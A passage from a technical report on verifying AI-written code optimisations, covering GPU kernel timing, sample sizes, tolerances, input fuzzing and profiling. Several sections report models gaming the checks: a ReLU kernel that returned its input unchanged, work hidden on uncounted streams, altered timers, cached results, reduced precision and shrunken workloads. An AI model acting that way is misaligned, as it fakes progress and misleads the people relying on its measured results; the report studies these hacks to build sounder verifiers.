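The CPU launches a kernel on the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. If the harness reads the CPU's clock straight after the launch, it measures only the time taken to launch the kernel. It must either wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock or use CUDA events, which are markers in the GPU's work queue that record when the GPU reaches them. A GPU can have several of these queues, called streams. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, lists two faults that make kernels look too fast: waiting at the wrong point, and timing one stream while the work runs on another.

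Launching a kernel also takes time. Dozens of problems in the original KernelBench ran for only microseconds on an H100 GPU, so launching the kernel could take longer than running it. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 13 microseconds. Suppose 5 of those were launch time. A kernel that did the remaining work twice as fast would take 9 microseconds in total, and the harness would report a speedup of 1.44× instead of 2×.

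The revision resized the problems at Levels 1 and 2 to run for between 1 and 15 milliseconds. ReLU's run time rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, and that of a square matrix multiplication from 0.347 to 3.81. Five microseconds of launch time is less than 0.1% of ReLU's new run time. The larger sizes give a better measure of the kernel itself, but some real programs run many tiny kernels, and every launch adds to their run time. For those programs, the verifier should keep the small sizes and time the whole sequence.

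### Other processes and processor cores

Other programs on the machine compete for cores, caches and memory bandwidth. Ma and colleagues run each task in a container, an isolated software environment, and give each container its own group of CPU cores. They keep the container software's management processes on separate cores and build the containers in advance so that nothing is installed during an evaluation.

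Timing is harder to control on shared machines. Open-source developers at Quansight Labs recommend running both versions of the code in the same job on the same machine and using only the ratio of their times. This cancels any slowness that lasts for the whole job. A shorter disturbance may affect only one version, so alternating between the two is better than finishing one before starting the other. In tests by Shetty and colleagues, models' speedups over the original code differed considerably between three machine configurations, but the expert-matching rate did not, because the expert's patch and the model's always ran on the same machine.

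Even on a quiet machine, Linux can move a process from one core to another. Arellano's *Where Did My Microseconds Go?* traces a timing error to such a move at Wafer, a company that benchmarks AI-written GPU kernels. Wafer's harness timed a reference kernel, spent about 30 seconds compiling the model's kernel, and then timed the model's kernel. During compilation, Linux moved the harness to a different core. The new core's cache didn't hold the data that the CPU reads at each kernel launch, so the next few launches were slow.

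In one test the reference took 16.39 microseconds. The model's kernel took 23.64 microseconds with no warm-up after compilation and 18.45 after ten warm-up launches. It was about 13% slower than the reference, but appeared 44% slower without warm-up. Arellano describes the warmed-up kernel as 12% faster, which these times contradict. When Arellano pinned the process to one core during compilation, the time without warm-up fell to 18.89 microseconds.

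No model had cheated, but an error like this can reorder a leaderboard because it affects only the code compiled after the reference and varies in size. In other tests, the kernel's time without warm-up ranged from 19.20 to 36.07 microseconds. Wafer's suite already used 500 warm-up launches, which removed nearly all of the error, so its published rankings were probably little affected. The harness now also pins the core and makes 5,000 warm-up launches.

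### Memory layout

A program's speed also depends on where its code and data sit in memory. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, showed how misleading this can be. They tested whether the compiler setting -O3 produces faster programs than the less aggressive -O2, using 12 C programs from SPEC, a standard benchmark suite. They varied two things that should not matter: the order in which the linker joins the compiled files, and the total size of the environment variables, the text settings that Unix passes to every program.

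The measured speedup from -O3 ranged from 0.92× to 1.10× on perlbench depending only on link order, and from 0.88× to 1.09× on lbm depending on the total size of the environment variables. Each value was repeatable, with a narrow confidence interval, so more runs of the same build would have narrowed the interval further without correcting the error.

The environment sits in memory next to the stack, where functions keep their local variables, so a larger environment shifts them all. The processor uses addresses to predict whether a read might overlap with an earlier, unfinished write, and delays the read if so. The hardware counter for blocked reads rose tenfold between perlbench's fastest and slowest environment sizes. Link order changes where the code sits in memory. Mytkowicz and colleagues found that one program's speed on a simulated processor depended on whether its busiest loop fitted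 in a single cache line, the small block of memory that a cache loads at once.

Typical effects were smaller. For the median program, the range was 2% for link order and 1% for environment size on the newer of their two processors, and 8% and 4% on the older one. Variation of this size is still enough to hide a gain of a few per cent or look like one, and editing the source code can also change the layout.

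Their main remedy was to randomise the setup. They ran perlbench with every combination of 22 link orders and 22 environment sizes, three times each, and compared the averages, which gave a speedup of 1.007 ± 0.003 for -O3. They also checked suspected causes by holding them fixed. When they kept the stack at a constant address, the size of the environment stopped mattering for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment elsewhere in memory.

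Curtsinger and Berger's *STABILIZER* (2013) automated the randomisation. Their tool places functions, stack frames and other data at random addresses and moves the functions and stack frames again every half second, so a single run averages over many layouts. The median slowdown was below 7%. With layout effects averaged out, they could not distinguish the benefit of -O3 over -O2 across the SPEC suite from random noise.

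The tool did not become standard. In *Stabilizer*, a later adaptation of the code, Rosbach describes the original as long unmaintained and reports crashes when the new version randomises code or the stack. Compiler developers still had the problem in 2016. *Towards ameliorating measurement bias in evaluating performance of generated code*, a talk at that year's European LLVM Developers Meeting, noted that clear improvements to a compiler often show up as slowdowns in some tests.

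A verifier can use the older remedy without special tools by building each version several times with random link orders, running each build with environments of random size, and comparing the averages. The extra builds are worthwhile when the claimed gain is a few per cent, but unnecessary for a 2× speedup.

### A timing procedure for GPU kernels

The procedure that Lin and colleagues use for SOL-ExecBench deals with most of these errors:

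| Step | Error it removes or reduces |
|---|---|
| Make 10 untimed warm-up runs in each trial | Start-up costs |
| Time 50 runs in each of 3 trials and report the mean | Random variation |
| Lock the GPU clock at 1,500 MHz | Changes in clock frequency |
| Write zeros to a 256 MB buffer before each timed run | Data left in the L2 cache |
| Copy the inputs to new addresses for each run | Reuse of results from earlier runs, and dependence on one lucky address |
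| Take times from CUDA events | Mistaking the launch for the whole run |
| Run one job per GPU at a time | Competition from other jobs |
| Run each submission in its own process | State left behind by other submissions |

The 150 timed runs give less information than 150 independent runs would, because runs in the same trial share their conditions. If the three trial means differ by more than the variation within trials can explain, something changed between trials, which a single overall mean would not show. The published procedure doesn't mention pinning the CPU core, although ten warm-up launches were enough to remove the effect in Arellano's test.

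At one millisecond each, 150 runs of a kernel take a fraction of a second, plus the time to clear the cache. For a repository workload that takes ten seconds, 150 runs would take 25 minutes, so the verifier has to determine how many runs are necessary.

### Simulation instead of a clock

Shypula and colleagues avoided noise by using a simulator. Their dataset, PIE, contains more than 77,000 pairs of slower and faster C++ programs from programming contests. They timed these programs with gem5, which simulates a processor in detail and calculates how long each program would take on it. A deterministic program gets the same time on every run, so one run is enough to reveal even a tiny difference. Other researchers can reproduce the result exactly, and gem5 can model chips that they don't own.

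But simulation is slow. Labelling the dataset took over 42.8 million simulations, and the team excluded test cases that ran for more than two minutes, which rules out many of the large inputs where efficiency matters most. Shetty and colleagues considered simulation impractical for codebases as large as GSO's. The results are also specific to the simulated chip, here a model of Intel's Skylake, and the code may rank differently on another chip.

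Memory layout can bias simulated run times too. Mytkowicz and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on m5, a predecessor of gem5, and found that the speedup from -O3 on one program ranged from 0.8× to 1.1× depending on link order. Repeating a simulation with a single layout would produce the same misleading result every time.

### How many runs a comparison needs

On real hardware, the number of runs needed depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a single run and the smallest reduction in run time $\delta$ worth detecting, both as percentages of the run time. The mean of $n$ runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two such means has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

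Two more choices are necessary. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a difference of size $\delta$ that really exists, usually 80%. Together they require $\delta$ to be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ times the standard deviation of the difference, which gives

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

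With 3% variation, detecting a 2% gain takes 36 runs of each version, since $15.7 \times (3/2)^2 \approx 35.3$. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. The table also gives figures for 11% variation, roughly the average that *SWE-Perf* (2025) measured on its own tasks.

| Reduction in run time | Runs of each version, 3% variation | Runs of each version, 11% variation |
|---|---|---|
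| 1% | 142 | 1,900 |
| 2% | 36 | 475 |
| 5% | 6 | 76 |
| 16.7% (a 1.2× speedup) | 1 | 7 |

The smallest run counts are too low, because the harness must also estimate the variation from the same runs, and it can't do that from one run. All the counts are valid only if the runs are independent and unbiased. If the layout of one build adds 3% to its time, running that build 36 times won't remove the 3%.

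Chen and colleagues report that GSO includes a performance test in a task only if the developers' change makes the test run at least 1.2× as fast, or 1.1× where a task has few tests. A 1.2× speedup cuts the run time by 16.7%, more than five times a 3% variation, so a few runs can confirm it and a layout bias of a few per cent won't reverse it. But the threshold leaves out gains of 5% or 10% that many projects would welcome.

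Results are still unstable for speedups close to a threshold. A test with a true speedup of exactly 1.2× will measure below the threshold about half the time. In Chen and colleagues' replays, the developers' patch was always faster than the original code on 91 of GSO's 102 tasks, but only 39 tasks satisfied the 1.2× rule (or its fallback) every time.

The same problem affects GSO's pass mark of 95% of the expert's speedup. Suppose a model's patch is exactly as fast as the expert's, and the harness times each once with 3% variation. The ratio of the two times then varies by about 4.2%, and the patch fails about one time in eight. With ten runs of each, it would almost never fail.

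SWE-Perf runs each version 20 times, which is enough to detect gains of about 10% when run times vary by 11%. It compares the times with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses their rank order instead of their means, so a few very slow runs have little influence. It also requires a gain of more than 5%, because a statistically detectable difference can still be too small to matter.

A fixed number of runs wastes time on code with steady run times and is too few for code with erratic ones. *Lessons Learned* (2025), which adapts a benchmark for parallel programs, uses the tool nanobench, which chooses the number of runs from the code's run time and variance. The number of runs should not depend on whether the change looks faster so far. A harness that keeps adding runs until the difference is significant at the 5% level will report false gains far more than 5% of the time.

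Repeating a measurement can't make it reliable if the workload is too small. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks of short Python functions in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*. Two of the benchmarks had timed each solution only once. Each of the 1,538 tasks comes with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. After 30 runs of both, the supposedly faster solution was significantly faster on only 94 tasks, or 6%.

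They inspected 308 of the other tasks by hand. In 99, the "faster" code had no meaningful improvement; one solution only reordered some conditions. In the remaining 209, the code had a plausible improvement, but the test inputs were too small to reveal it. When Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests, about a quarter of 1,345 previously undecided tasks showed a significant gain. Enlarging the input often takes less computing time than adding runs, because it makes the gain larger relative to the noise.

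### What to report to the model

A model told only that an edit gave a 1.02× speedup may build later edits on a change that did nothing. The verifier should also report the time of each version, the spread across runs, the number of runs, and whether the difference exceeds measurement noise. Suppose the baseline averages 140 milliseconds and the changed code 137.2, both with a standard deviation of 4.2. After 36 runs of each, the 95% confidence interval for the saving is about 0.8 to 4.8 milliseconds, so the change probably helps. After only five runs of each, the interval runs from a slowdown of about 3 milliseconds to a saving of about 9, and the verifier should report the result as inconclusive.

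"Undecided" differs from "no gain". A model can respond to an undecided result by asking for more runs or a larger input, or by dropping an edit that can't matter much either way. Dropping the question makes sense for the last two patches in Deng and colleagues' NumPy example, at 5.87× and 5.85×, because establishing a difference that small at 3% variation would take about 1,200 runs of each patch.

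Speed differences are often too small to distinguish from noise. In *SWE-Opt* (2026), most model-written patches that passed the correctness tests had no effect on speed that the noise filter could detect, and some made the code slower. When choosing compiler settings for a baseline, *Accelerate Bench* (2026) prefers a simpler configuration if it runs within 2% of the fastest time. The same rule would suit patches, since picking the fastest of many near-equal candidates mostly selects for lucky timings.

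The verifier should take these times with no profiler attached, because a profiler adds work, and the amount depends on the code. Suppose a program takes 2 seconds and calls one small function ten million times. A profiler that adds 50 nanoseconds to each call raises the measured time to 2.5 seconds. A patch that moves the function's code into its caller cuts the real time to 1.9 seconds. The profiled time is now also 1.9 seconds, because the profiler no longer has those calls to record. The true speedup is 1.05×, but the profiled times give 1.32×. A model rewarded on the profiled times would learn to remove function calls whether or not they were slow.

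Reading hardware counters can also disturb the timing. GPU profilers often run a kernel several times to collect all the requested counters, and adding counter-reading code to a program can shift its memory layout. Mytkowicz and colleagues put their counter-reading code in a separate library that runs only before the program's main function starts and after it ends. A verifier can avoid the problem by running the code twice, once without a profiler to score its speed and once with a profiler to explain it.

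## Checking that the timed code does the required work

A precise run time is of little use if the code did less work than the task required. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) split the check into three conditions in *KernelAudit*. The output must match the reference on valid inputs. If the task calls for a new kernel, the submitted code must do the core work itself. The measured time must cover all the work that produced the output. A kernel can meet two of these conditions and fail the third, so the verifier has to check each separately.

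### Tolerances for floating-point results

A correctness gate usually runs the changed code and a trusted reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs. For text or whole numbers, it can require an exact match. With floating-point numbers, the processor rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating point, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU kernel that sums an array in parallel adds the numbers in a different order from the reference, so the two results can differ slightly even if both programs are right.

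The gate therefore accepts differences up to a tolerance. Zhang and colleagues estimate that summing a million 32-bit numbers in a different order causes an error of about 0.0001, which can grow to 0.0006 over several such steps. They set the tolerance at 0.001, ten times the KernelBench default. At the default of 0.0001, GPT-5.5 solved 83% of the single operations at Level 1 instead of 99%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The average covers only accepted kernels, and the stricter tolerance had mostly rejected kernels that add up many numbers, which were also the slow ones.

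A more principled way to set the tolerance is to measure the reference's own error. Lin and colleagues run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance required for its outputs to match across runs, and add a 25% margin. Li, Song and colleagues run the reference in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision and base the tolerance on four times the difference. If the reference is so imprecise that the relative tolerance would exceed 0.001, they record the comparison as unresolved.

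### Varying the values and sizes of the inputs

Most gates generate random inputs from a recorded seed so that anyone can repeat a failed test exactly. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested each program on 1,000 random inputs because they found the five used in earlier work insufficient.

Testing more inputs from the same range doesn't expose errors that occur only outside it. KernelBench's standard tests draw values between 0 and 1. For ReLU, which changes only negative numbers, GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The code passed because no test input was negative, and its 374× speedup was the highest in Zhang and colleagues' study.

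Zhang and colleagues therefore tested each kernel on four versions of the inputs:

| Input values | Errors they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the values |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Numbers too small to represent, and division by nearly zero |
| Multiplied by −1 | Code that is right only for positive numbers |

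The negated inputs exposed the ReLU shortcut and caught more failures than any other version. The scaled inputs caught errors that look accidental. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This saves a pass over the data but subtracts two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 on the larger ones and 0.089 on the smaller ones. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models had written a kernel that passed the standard test but failed on one of the four versions.

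Other mistakes appear only at certain array sizes, and Zhang and colleagues kept the size fixed. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) collected 24 small programs, 15 of them correct and nine with planted mistakes of a kind that language models make. A conventional test, with one array size and a fixed tolerance, passed all nine faulty programs. Sarkar then used fuzzing, running each program on 30 randomly generated inputs of varying size in each number format and comparing the results with a 64-bit reference. Fuzzing flagged all nine faulty programs and passed all 15 correct ones. For an extended set of 26 programs, the verdicts were identical on five types of GPU.

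One of the planted mistakes was in softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each number and divides each result by their total. A GPU processes rows in blocks, and a row that doesn't fill its block needs padding. The padding should be minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, but the faulty kernel used 0, whose exponential is 1. In a block of four, a row of three zeros then gets weights of 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so the error disappears. The kernel failed on 13 of 30 random sizes and on none of 10 regular ones.

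Since Sarkar planted the mistakes, the result shows which errors fuzzing can find, but not how often models make them. Some were also very large. One program left out a factor of one half, which doubled every output. A tolerance of 0.001 would reject that on ordinary inputs, so the conventional test must have been much looser. The softmax case is better evidence, because the faulty kernel gives the right answer at a regular size, where no tolerance can expose it.

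The verifier should test every size and range of values that the code has to support, because varying only one of them can miss problems. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut applied only at the exact size used in the test and ran a genuine kernel at every other size, so varying only the size would have missed it. Varying only the values would miss the softmax error.

Test inputs also lose their value if the model learns too much about them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden test it failed could adjust its output to pass that test without fixing the fault. A safer approach is to give the model separate, visible tests for debugging and keep the acceptance tests hidden.

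### Tests for a change to a repository

An established library already has tests, but often too many to run after every edit. In the SWE-fficiency tasks that Deng and colleagues used, the pandas data-analysis library has about 170,000 tests on average. Their controller uses pytest-testmon, a tool that records which Python code each test executes and then runs only the tests that a change could affect. This cut the number of tests run by 47% to 98% on SWE-fficiency and by 66% to 99% on GSO, depending on the library.

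Some tests had failed before the model changed anything, or failed only now and then. Deng and colleagues ran each suite five times, with different seeds and in random order, and removed every test that failed at least once. Otherwise the model might have used its budget on a fault it hadn't caused.

Part of the saving probably comes from missing relevant tests. The tool doesn't follow code in C, C++ or Rust, so a change to such code may trigger no tests. On the GSO tasks for tokenizers, a library written largely in Rust, it selected an average of one test out of 125. The benchmark's own tests still check the final patch, so this doesn't inflate the score, but the model may not find out in time that it has broken something.

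Giving the agent test results made its patches correct more often, but not faster. When the agent received only run times, 80% of its final patches on the SWE-fficiency sample were correct. Adding test results raised this to 93%, while the expert-matching rate stayed at 46% once cheating patches were removed. On GSO, correctness rose from 91% to 96%, but the expert-matching rate fell from 29% to 21%. Deng and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so some of that fall may be due to chance.

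### Proofs of equivalence

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. A formal equivalence checker tries to prove that two pieces of code agree on every input. Alive2 does this for the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. It translates the old and new versions into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for an input on which the new version does something that the old one doesn't allow. If the solver finds one, the verifier can return it to the model as a counterexample. If the solver proves there is none, the change is safe within the limits of the check. The LLM-VeriOpt project uses Alive2's verdicts to train a language model to optimise LLVM code.

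Alive2 follows loops for only a fixed number of iterations, so its proof doesn't cover longer runs, and its solver can time out on large functions. Exact equivalence is also too strict for many GPU kernels, because adding numbers in a different order can slightly change a floating-point result.

A proof of equivalence also contains no information about speed, since unchanged code and code with pointless extra work are both equivalent to the original. A model rewarded only for proofs could get the maximum reward by returning the original program, so the verifier still needs a timer or some other estimate of speed.

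### Finding out which code did the work

A submission can produce the right output by calling an existing library, which is acceptable for some tasks but not others. A call to a better library helps someone who just wants a faster program, but it is no use if the purpose is to obtain a new kernel or to train a model to write one. Li, Song and colleagues give the example of a library routine that adds two arrays. A task may allow it for a small final step after a custom matrix multiplication, but if the task is to write an addition kernel, the same call performs the entire computation.

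Yang and colleagues measured how much GPU time each submission spent in FlyDSL, the language their tasks required. Moonshot's model Kimi-K2.6 got 23 operations fully correct, but only ten spent more than half of their GPU time in FlyDSL code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 18 correct, and six ran mostly in FlyDSL. Claude Opus 4.7 got 24 correct, and 26 ran mostly in FlyDSL, so it had written its own FlyDSL code even for some operations that failed the tests. A ranking by correctness alone would put Kimi-K2.6 and Opus 4.7 almost level.

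In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) found six ways a submission could appear to use a custom kernel without doing the required work in it. Their verifier first checks the program without running it. It follows every reference to other code from the point where execution begins, and gives no reward if none leads to a custom kernel. A program can still refer to a kernel that never runs, or run one and ignore its result, so a second language model looks for such cases.

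Li, Song and colleagues check the dependence directly by rerunning the program with the results of suspect library calls replaced by random noise. If the final output changes, it depends on the library's work, and the task's rules determine whether that is allowed. None of these checks can detect when a model has written a real kernel only for the easiest part of a task, which is a problem for reward design.

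### Work that the timer misses

Li, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on KernelBench with the measured speedup as its reward. KernelBench's timer measured only the main GPU stream. Of the 250 programs the model produced in early training, 82 put work on other streams, so the timer stopped before that work had finished, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18×. The corrected timer waits for the work on every stream to finish before it stops.

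The final model achieved an average speedup of 3.12×, with a median of 1.42×. The difference from 18× doesn't measure the effect of the timing fault alone, because Li, Wang and colleagues also made other changes to prevent reward hacking. For instance, they had found that the model reduced batch sizes and other settings to make the task smaller.

Lin and colleagues found a wider range of problems when they ran an optimising agent on SOL-ExecBench. Their checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Of all submissions, 6.4% calculated at a lower precision than the task required. Another 3.3% altered the timing functions, 2.5% hid work on other streams, and 1.6% returned stored results. The table lists what the verifier needs to record in each case.

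| Reason for the low time | Fact the verifier had not recorded | Check that records it |
|---|---|---|
| Work continued on another stream or thread | Whether all the work had finished when the clock stopped | Wait for every stream and count the active threads |
| The program postponed the calculation | Whether the output existed when the clock stopped | Accept only ordinary, fully calculated arrays |
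| The program returned a stored result | Whether the calculation took place during the timed run | Use fresh inputs for each run |
| The program stopped calculating after it passed the test | Whether later outputs were also right | Test several times with new random inputs |
| The program used lower precision | How accurate the calculation was | Tighten the tolerance |
| The program altered the timer | Whether the timing functions were still the original ones | Compare their memory addresses before and after the run |

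Lower precision isn't always cheating. Lin and colleagues allow it if the output has the right data type and stays within a tight tolerance, much as a KernelBench submission may use TF32. Without this allowance, they would have flagged about 8% of submissions.

A verifier can also look more closely at implausibly fast times. Lin and colleagues investigate any time below the hardware limit, since either the limit is wrong or the program skipped some work. Li, Wang and colleagues repeat the measurement on a second GPU of the same type if the speedup is above 3× or more than twice the previous best. This catches random timing errors, but a program that hides work on one GPU will also hide it on another.

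### Timing only the first run

The script that times a SWE-fficiency task runs the same workload many times in one process. A program can therefore store the first result and return it in later runs, which greatly reduces the average time. Deng and colleagues tested how strongly this affects an agent given only the measured time.

An agent running GPT-5.1 had up to five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and its only performance feedback was the average over repeated runs. It matched the human expert on 62% of tasks. A detector then flagged 18 of these patches as hacks, which lowered the figure to 44%. Fourteen of the 18 stored results or kept some other state between runs. The paper also describes one patch that postponed a calculation whose result the script never used, one that edited test files, and one that formatted only the first and last rows of a large array.

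Deng and colleagues then changed the script to time only the first run and ran the agent again. This time the detector flagged only three patches. The expert-matching rate fell to 49% including hacks. Excluding hacks, it was 46%, two percentage points higher than under the old timing rule, but that difference may be chance because each set-up was run only once. The new rule removed most of the false gains, and there is no sign that it removed any real ones.

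| Feedback to the agent | Expert-matching rate | Flagged patches | Rate without flagged patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over repeated runs | 62% | 18 | 44% |
| First run only | 49% | 3 | 46% |

The effect may depend on the model. In Deng and colleagues' full system, which also times only the first run, the detector lowered the expert-matching rate from 75% to 74% with GPT-5.1 and from 46% to 32% with the open-weight model Kimi-K2.

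Whether to time the first run or follow the usual practice of making untimed warm-up runs depends on how people use the code and how long it takes to start. First-run timing suits a library function that a user typically calls once on a large dataset, because start-up time is then either small or a real part of the user's wait. In Deng and colleagues' tests, using a single run added variation of less than 3% on average. Warm-up runs suit a short GPU kernel that a program calls thousands of times, because a few slow launches, like those Arellano traced, would hardly matter over so many calls.

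A harness can warm up the code on one set of inputs and then time it on inputs it has never seen. By then the code has compiled and loaded, but it has no stored answers for the new inputs. These inputs should contain different values. Lin and colleagues copy the same values to new addresses, which stops programs from reusing answers stored by address, but they rely on a model judge to catch programs that store answers by the input's contents.

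Strict first-run timing also takes longer, because every measurement needs a new process. Suppose a workload takes one second, and starting the process and loading the data takes five. Thirty-six timed runs take 41 seconds in one process and 216 seconds in separate processes.

Storing results can be a good optimisation if real programs often repeat the same call. The workload should then repeat inputs about as often as users do, so that the measured gain matches the real one. The correctness gate must also change the data between calls, because a stored result is wrong once its input has changed. This matters for several of the flagged patches, which stored results inside pandas tables and indexes, because users often modify tables.

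### What the defences miss and cost

Different detectors find different problems. SWE-fficiency's detector looks for code that checks whether it is in a timing run or a correctness test and behaves differently in each. Deng and colleagues found that it missed patches that stored results, and that GSO's detector, a language model that reads the patch, was better at finding them. They combined the two detectors and reviewed the flagged patches by hand.

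Models used as judges often disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the source code of 453 kernels that had passed all four input tests and beaten the stronger baseline. At least one judge flagged 48 of them, but only six were flagged by both. After a manual review, Zhang and colleagues considered four of the six to be genuine hacks and the other two to be legitimate specialisation for one array size.

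Counting only the kernels that both judges flag reduces false alarms, but it can also discard correct warnings. Claude alone flagged eight kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as wrong simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Most of the 34 kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged differed from the reference in how they handled special cases, such as not-a-number (NaN) values. Whether that difference is an error depends on the task.

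Even when the judges agree, their reasons can be wrong. One of the four confirmed hacks computes the running product of a row of numbers and stops when it reaches zero. Claude said the remaining results would be wrong for larger inputs, but multiplying zero by any finite number still gives zero. GPT-5.5 correctly explained that the results differ only if an infinite or undefined value comes later. The real objection is that the test inputs let the kernel stop unusually early, because a long product of numbers between 0 and 1 soon becomes too small to represent and rounds to zero. A test on larger values would have shown how much of the kernel's 4.3× speedup remained.

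Strict rules can exclude legitimate techniques. Lin and colleagues forbid additional GPU streams because work on them is hard to time. But streams also let independent tasks run in parallel, and PyTorch's compiler can use them in the baseline, so a submission may be denied a technique that the baseline uses. Lin and colleagues accept this limitation because large language-model kernels usually gain little from multiple streams. Li, Wang and colleagues allow additional streams and wait for all of them to finish, which requires the verifier to find every stream.

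Li, Song and colleagues measured how often six existing verifiers accept faulty kernels and reject correct ones, using 716 kernels from seven collections. Depending on the verifier, 52% to 67% of the accepted kernels that the audit could classify failed it. These percentages don't estimate how many accepted kernels are bad in practice, because the collections include deliberately faulty examples and the audit left some kernels unclassified. The verifiers also rejected 5% to 12% of the 172 kernels that passed the audit, an error that can make a model abandon a good idea.

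Li, Song and colleagues' own audit is more reliable but often reaches no verdict. When they used it to select kernels for 232 tasks, it accepted one for only 62. Separate reviews found 60 of those kernels safe and one unsafe, and one was not reviewed. The existing verifiers selected a kernel for 40% to 91% of tasks, but 15% to 41% of their selections were unsafe. A verifier this cautious should report "unresolved" separately from "failed" and list the missing evidence, so that the model can choose between fixing the kernel and making it easier to check.

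## Showing the model where the time goes

A correct patch often fails to speed up a program because it changes code that takes little of the run time. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added known causes of slowness to seven open-source applications, each made of many small services that communicate over a network. Coding agents then tried to restore the lost speed. In 1,755 runs on 65 tasks, the most common failure was a patch that passed the tests and followed the rules but had no measurable effect on response time. The best combination of model and agent software removed 42% of the added delay on average.

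Experienced engineers who looked only at how the slowed systems behaved while running identified the added fault in 81.5% of cases, so the information needed to find these faults was usually available. The agents could run the load test themselves, but they weren't told to measure anything. In their standard instructions for GSO, Shetty and colleagues do tell agents to write a script that times the example and to run it again after each edit. The instructions don't mention a profiler, so an agent that follows them learns whether an edit helped but not where to make the next one.

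### Instrumenting and sampling profilers

An instrumenting profiler runs extra code whenever a function starts or ends. Python's built-in profiler, cProfile, works this way. It counts every call and measures how long each one takes, but overstates the time spent in small functions that run often.

A sampling profiler takes periodic snapshots of the call stack, the chain of functions active at that moment. Its overhead depends on the sampling rate, not the number of calls. But it doesn't count calls, so it can't distinguish one three-second call from a million three-microsecond calls. The slow call probably needs a better algorithm, whereas the million short ones may mean that the program is repeating work.

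Samples also give only an estimate. If a function's true share of the run time is $p$ and the profiler takes $n$ independent samples, the measured share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 samples, a function measured at 30% probably has a true share between 27% and 33%, while one measured at 1% could have a share from about 0.4% to 1.6%. That many samples is enough to find the main bottleneck but not to rank dozens of minor functions.

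Some sampling profilers record a function only while it is using the processor. Peng and colleagues use this kind and acknowledge that it makes their system favour code that computes over code that waits. In an application built from network services, a service uses almost no processor time while it waits half a second for a reply, so such a profile would hardly show the delay.

### Why the calling functions matter

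To build a profile, a sampling profiler merges identical call stacks and counts them. In this invented example, it took 1,000 samples:

| Call stack | Samples |
|---|---|
| main → report → format → copy | 450 |
| main → report → format | 100 |
| main → search → compare | 300 |
| main → search → copy | 50 |
| main → search | 100 |

The function at the end of each stack was running when the profiler took the sample. The self time of `copy` is therefore 50% of the run time, and that of `format` is only 10%. But the total time of `format`, which includes its calls to `copy`, is 55%. *AgentPProf* (2026) gives an example in which the time spent allocating memory counts towards the parser that requested it, the function that called the parser and the main program.

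A list of self times would put `copy` at the top and suggest making it faster. The stacks show that 90% of its time, or 45% of the program's total running time, comes from calls by `format`. If `format` can work without copying, the program becomes up to 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8 times as fast without any change to `copy`. Removing the copying from `search` would save at most 5% of the total.

### Compiled code beneath Python

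Many Python libraries do their heavy work in compiled languages such as C, C++ or Rust. cProfile can measure how long a call into compiled code takes, but it can't show what happens inside it. Deng and colleagues found that coding agents often either skip profiling or use cProfile, and make small edits to the outer Python code. Their own system uses py-spy, a sampling profiler that records both Python functions and the compiled functions they call.

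The cause can also lie below the library, in the operating system. Linux's profiler, perf, can record stacks from both programs and the operating system. *Offloading Data Center Tax* (2025) uses perf and sorts the samples by the lowest function in each stack to measure how much time servers spend on different kinds of overhead. *Argus* (2026) describes an agent that traces a slowdown to a particular path through the operating system's code. The agent compares call counts and delays on the slow machine with a profile of the same workload on an idle one. This comparison is useful because a path can take a large share of the time even when nothing is wrong.

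### From raw samples to a short report

Deng and colleagues' system, PerfAgent, prepares its profile in five steps:

1. It runs the workload repeatedly until py-spy has taken about 1,000 samples.
2. It discards samples from setup, such as reading or creating the input data.
3. It combines the remaining samples into a list of hotspots, the functions that take the most time. Each entry gives the file, function, line number, full call stack, self time and total time.
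4. It marks functions in outside libraries, which the agent should not edit.
5. A separate call to a language model condenses the list into a short summary in plain English.

The summary comes with the advice to speed up the bottleneck or call it less often.

The NumPy task from the start of the report, to speed up a function that replaces text in every string of an array, shows how the updated summary after each patch can change an agent's approach. With GPT-5.1, the five patches went as follows:

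| Patch | Main cost shown by the latest profile | Change | Speedup over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The call itself and a general routine for applying string functions | Shortcut for single-value arguments | 1.40× |
| 2 | Creating an object for each string and tracking references to it | Skip a conversion between arrays | 2.36× |
| 3 | The same object creation and tracking | New C routine for this function | 5.56× |
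| 4 | Measuring the length of each string | Remove that scan | 5.87× |
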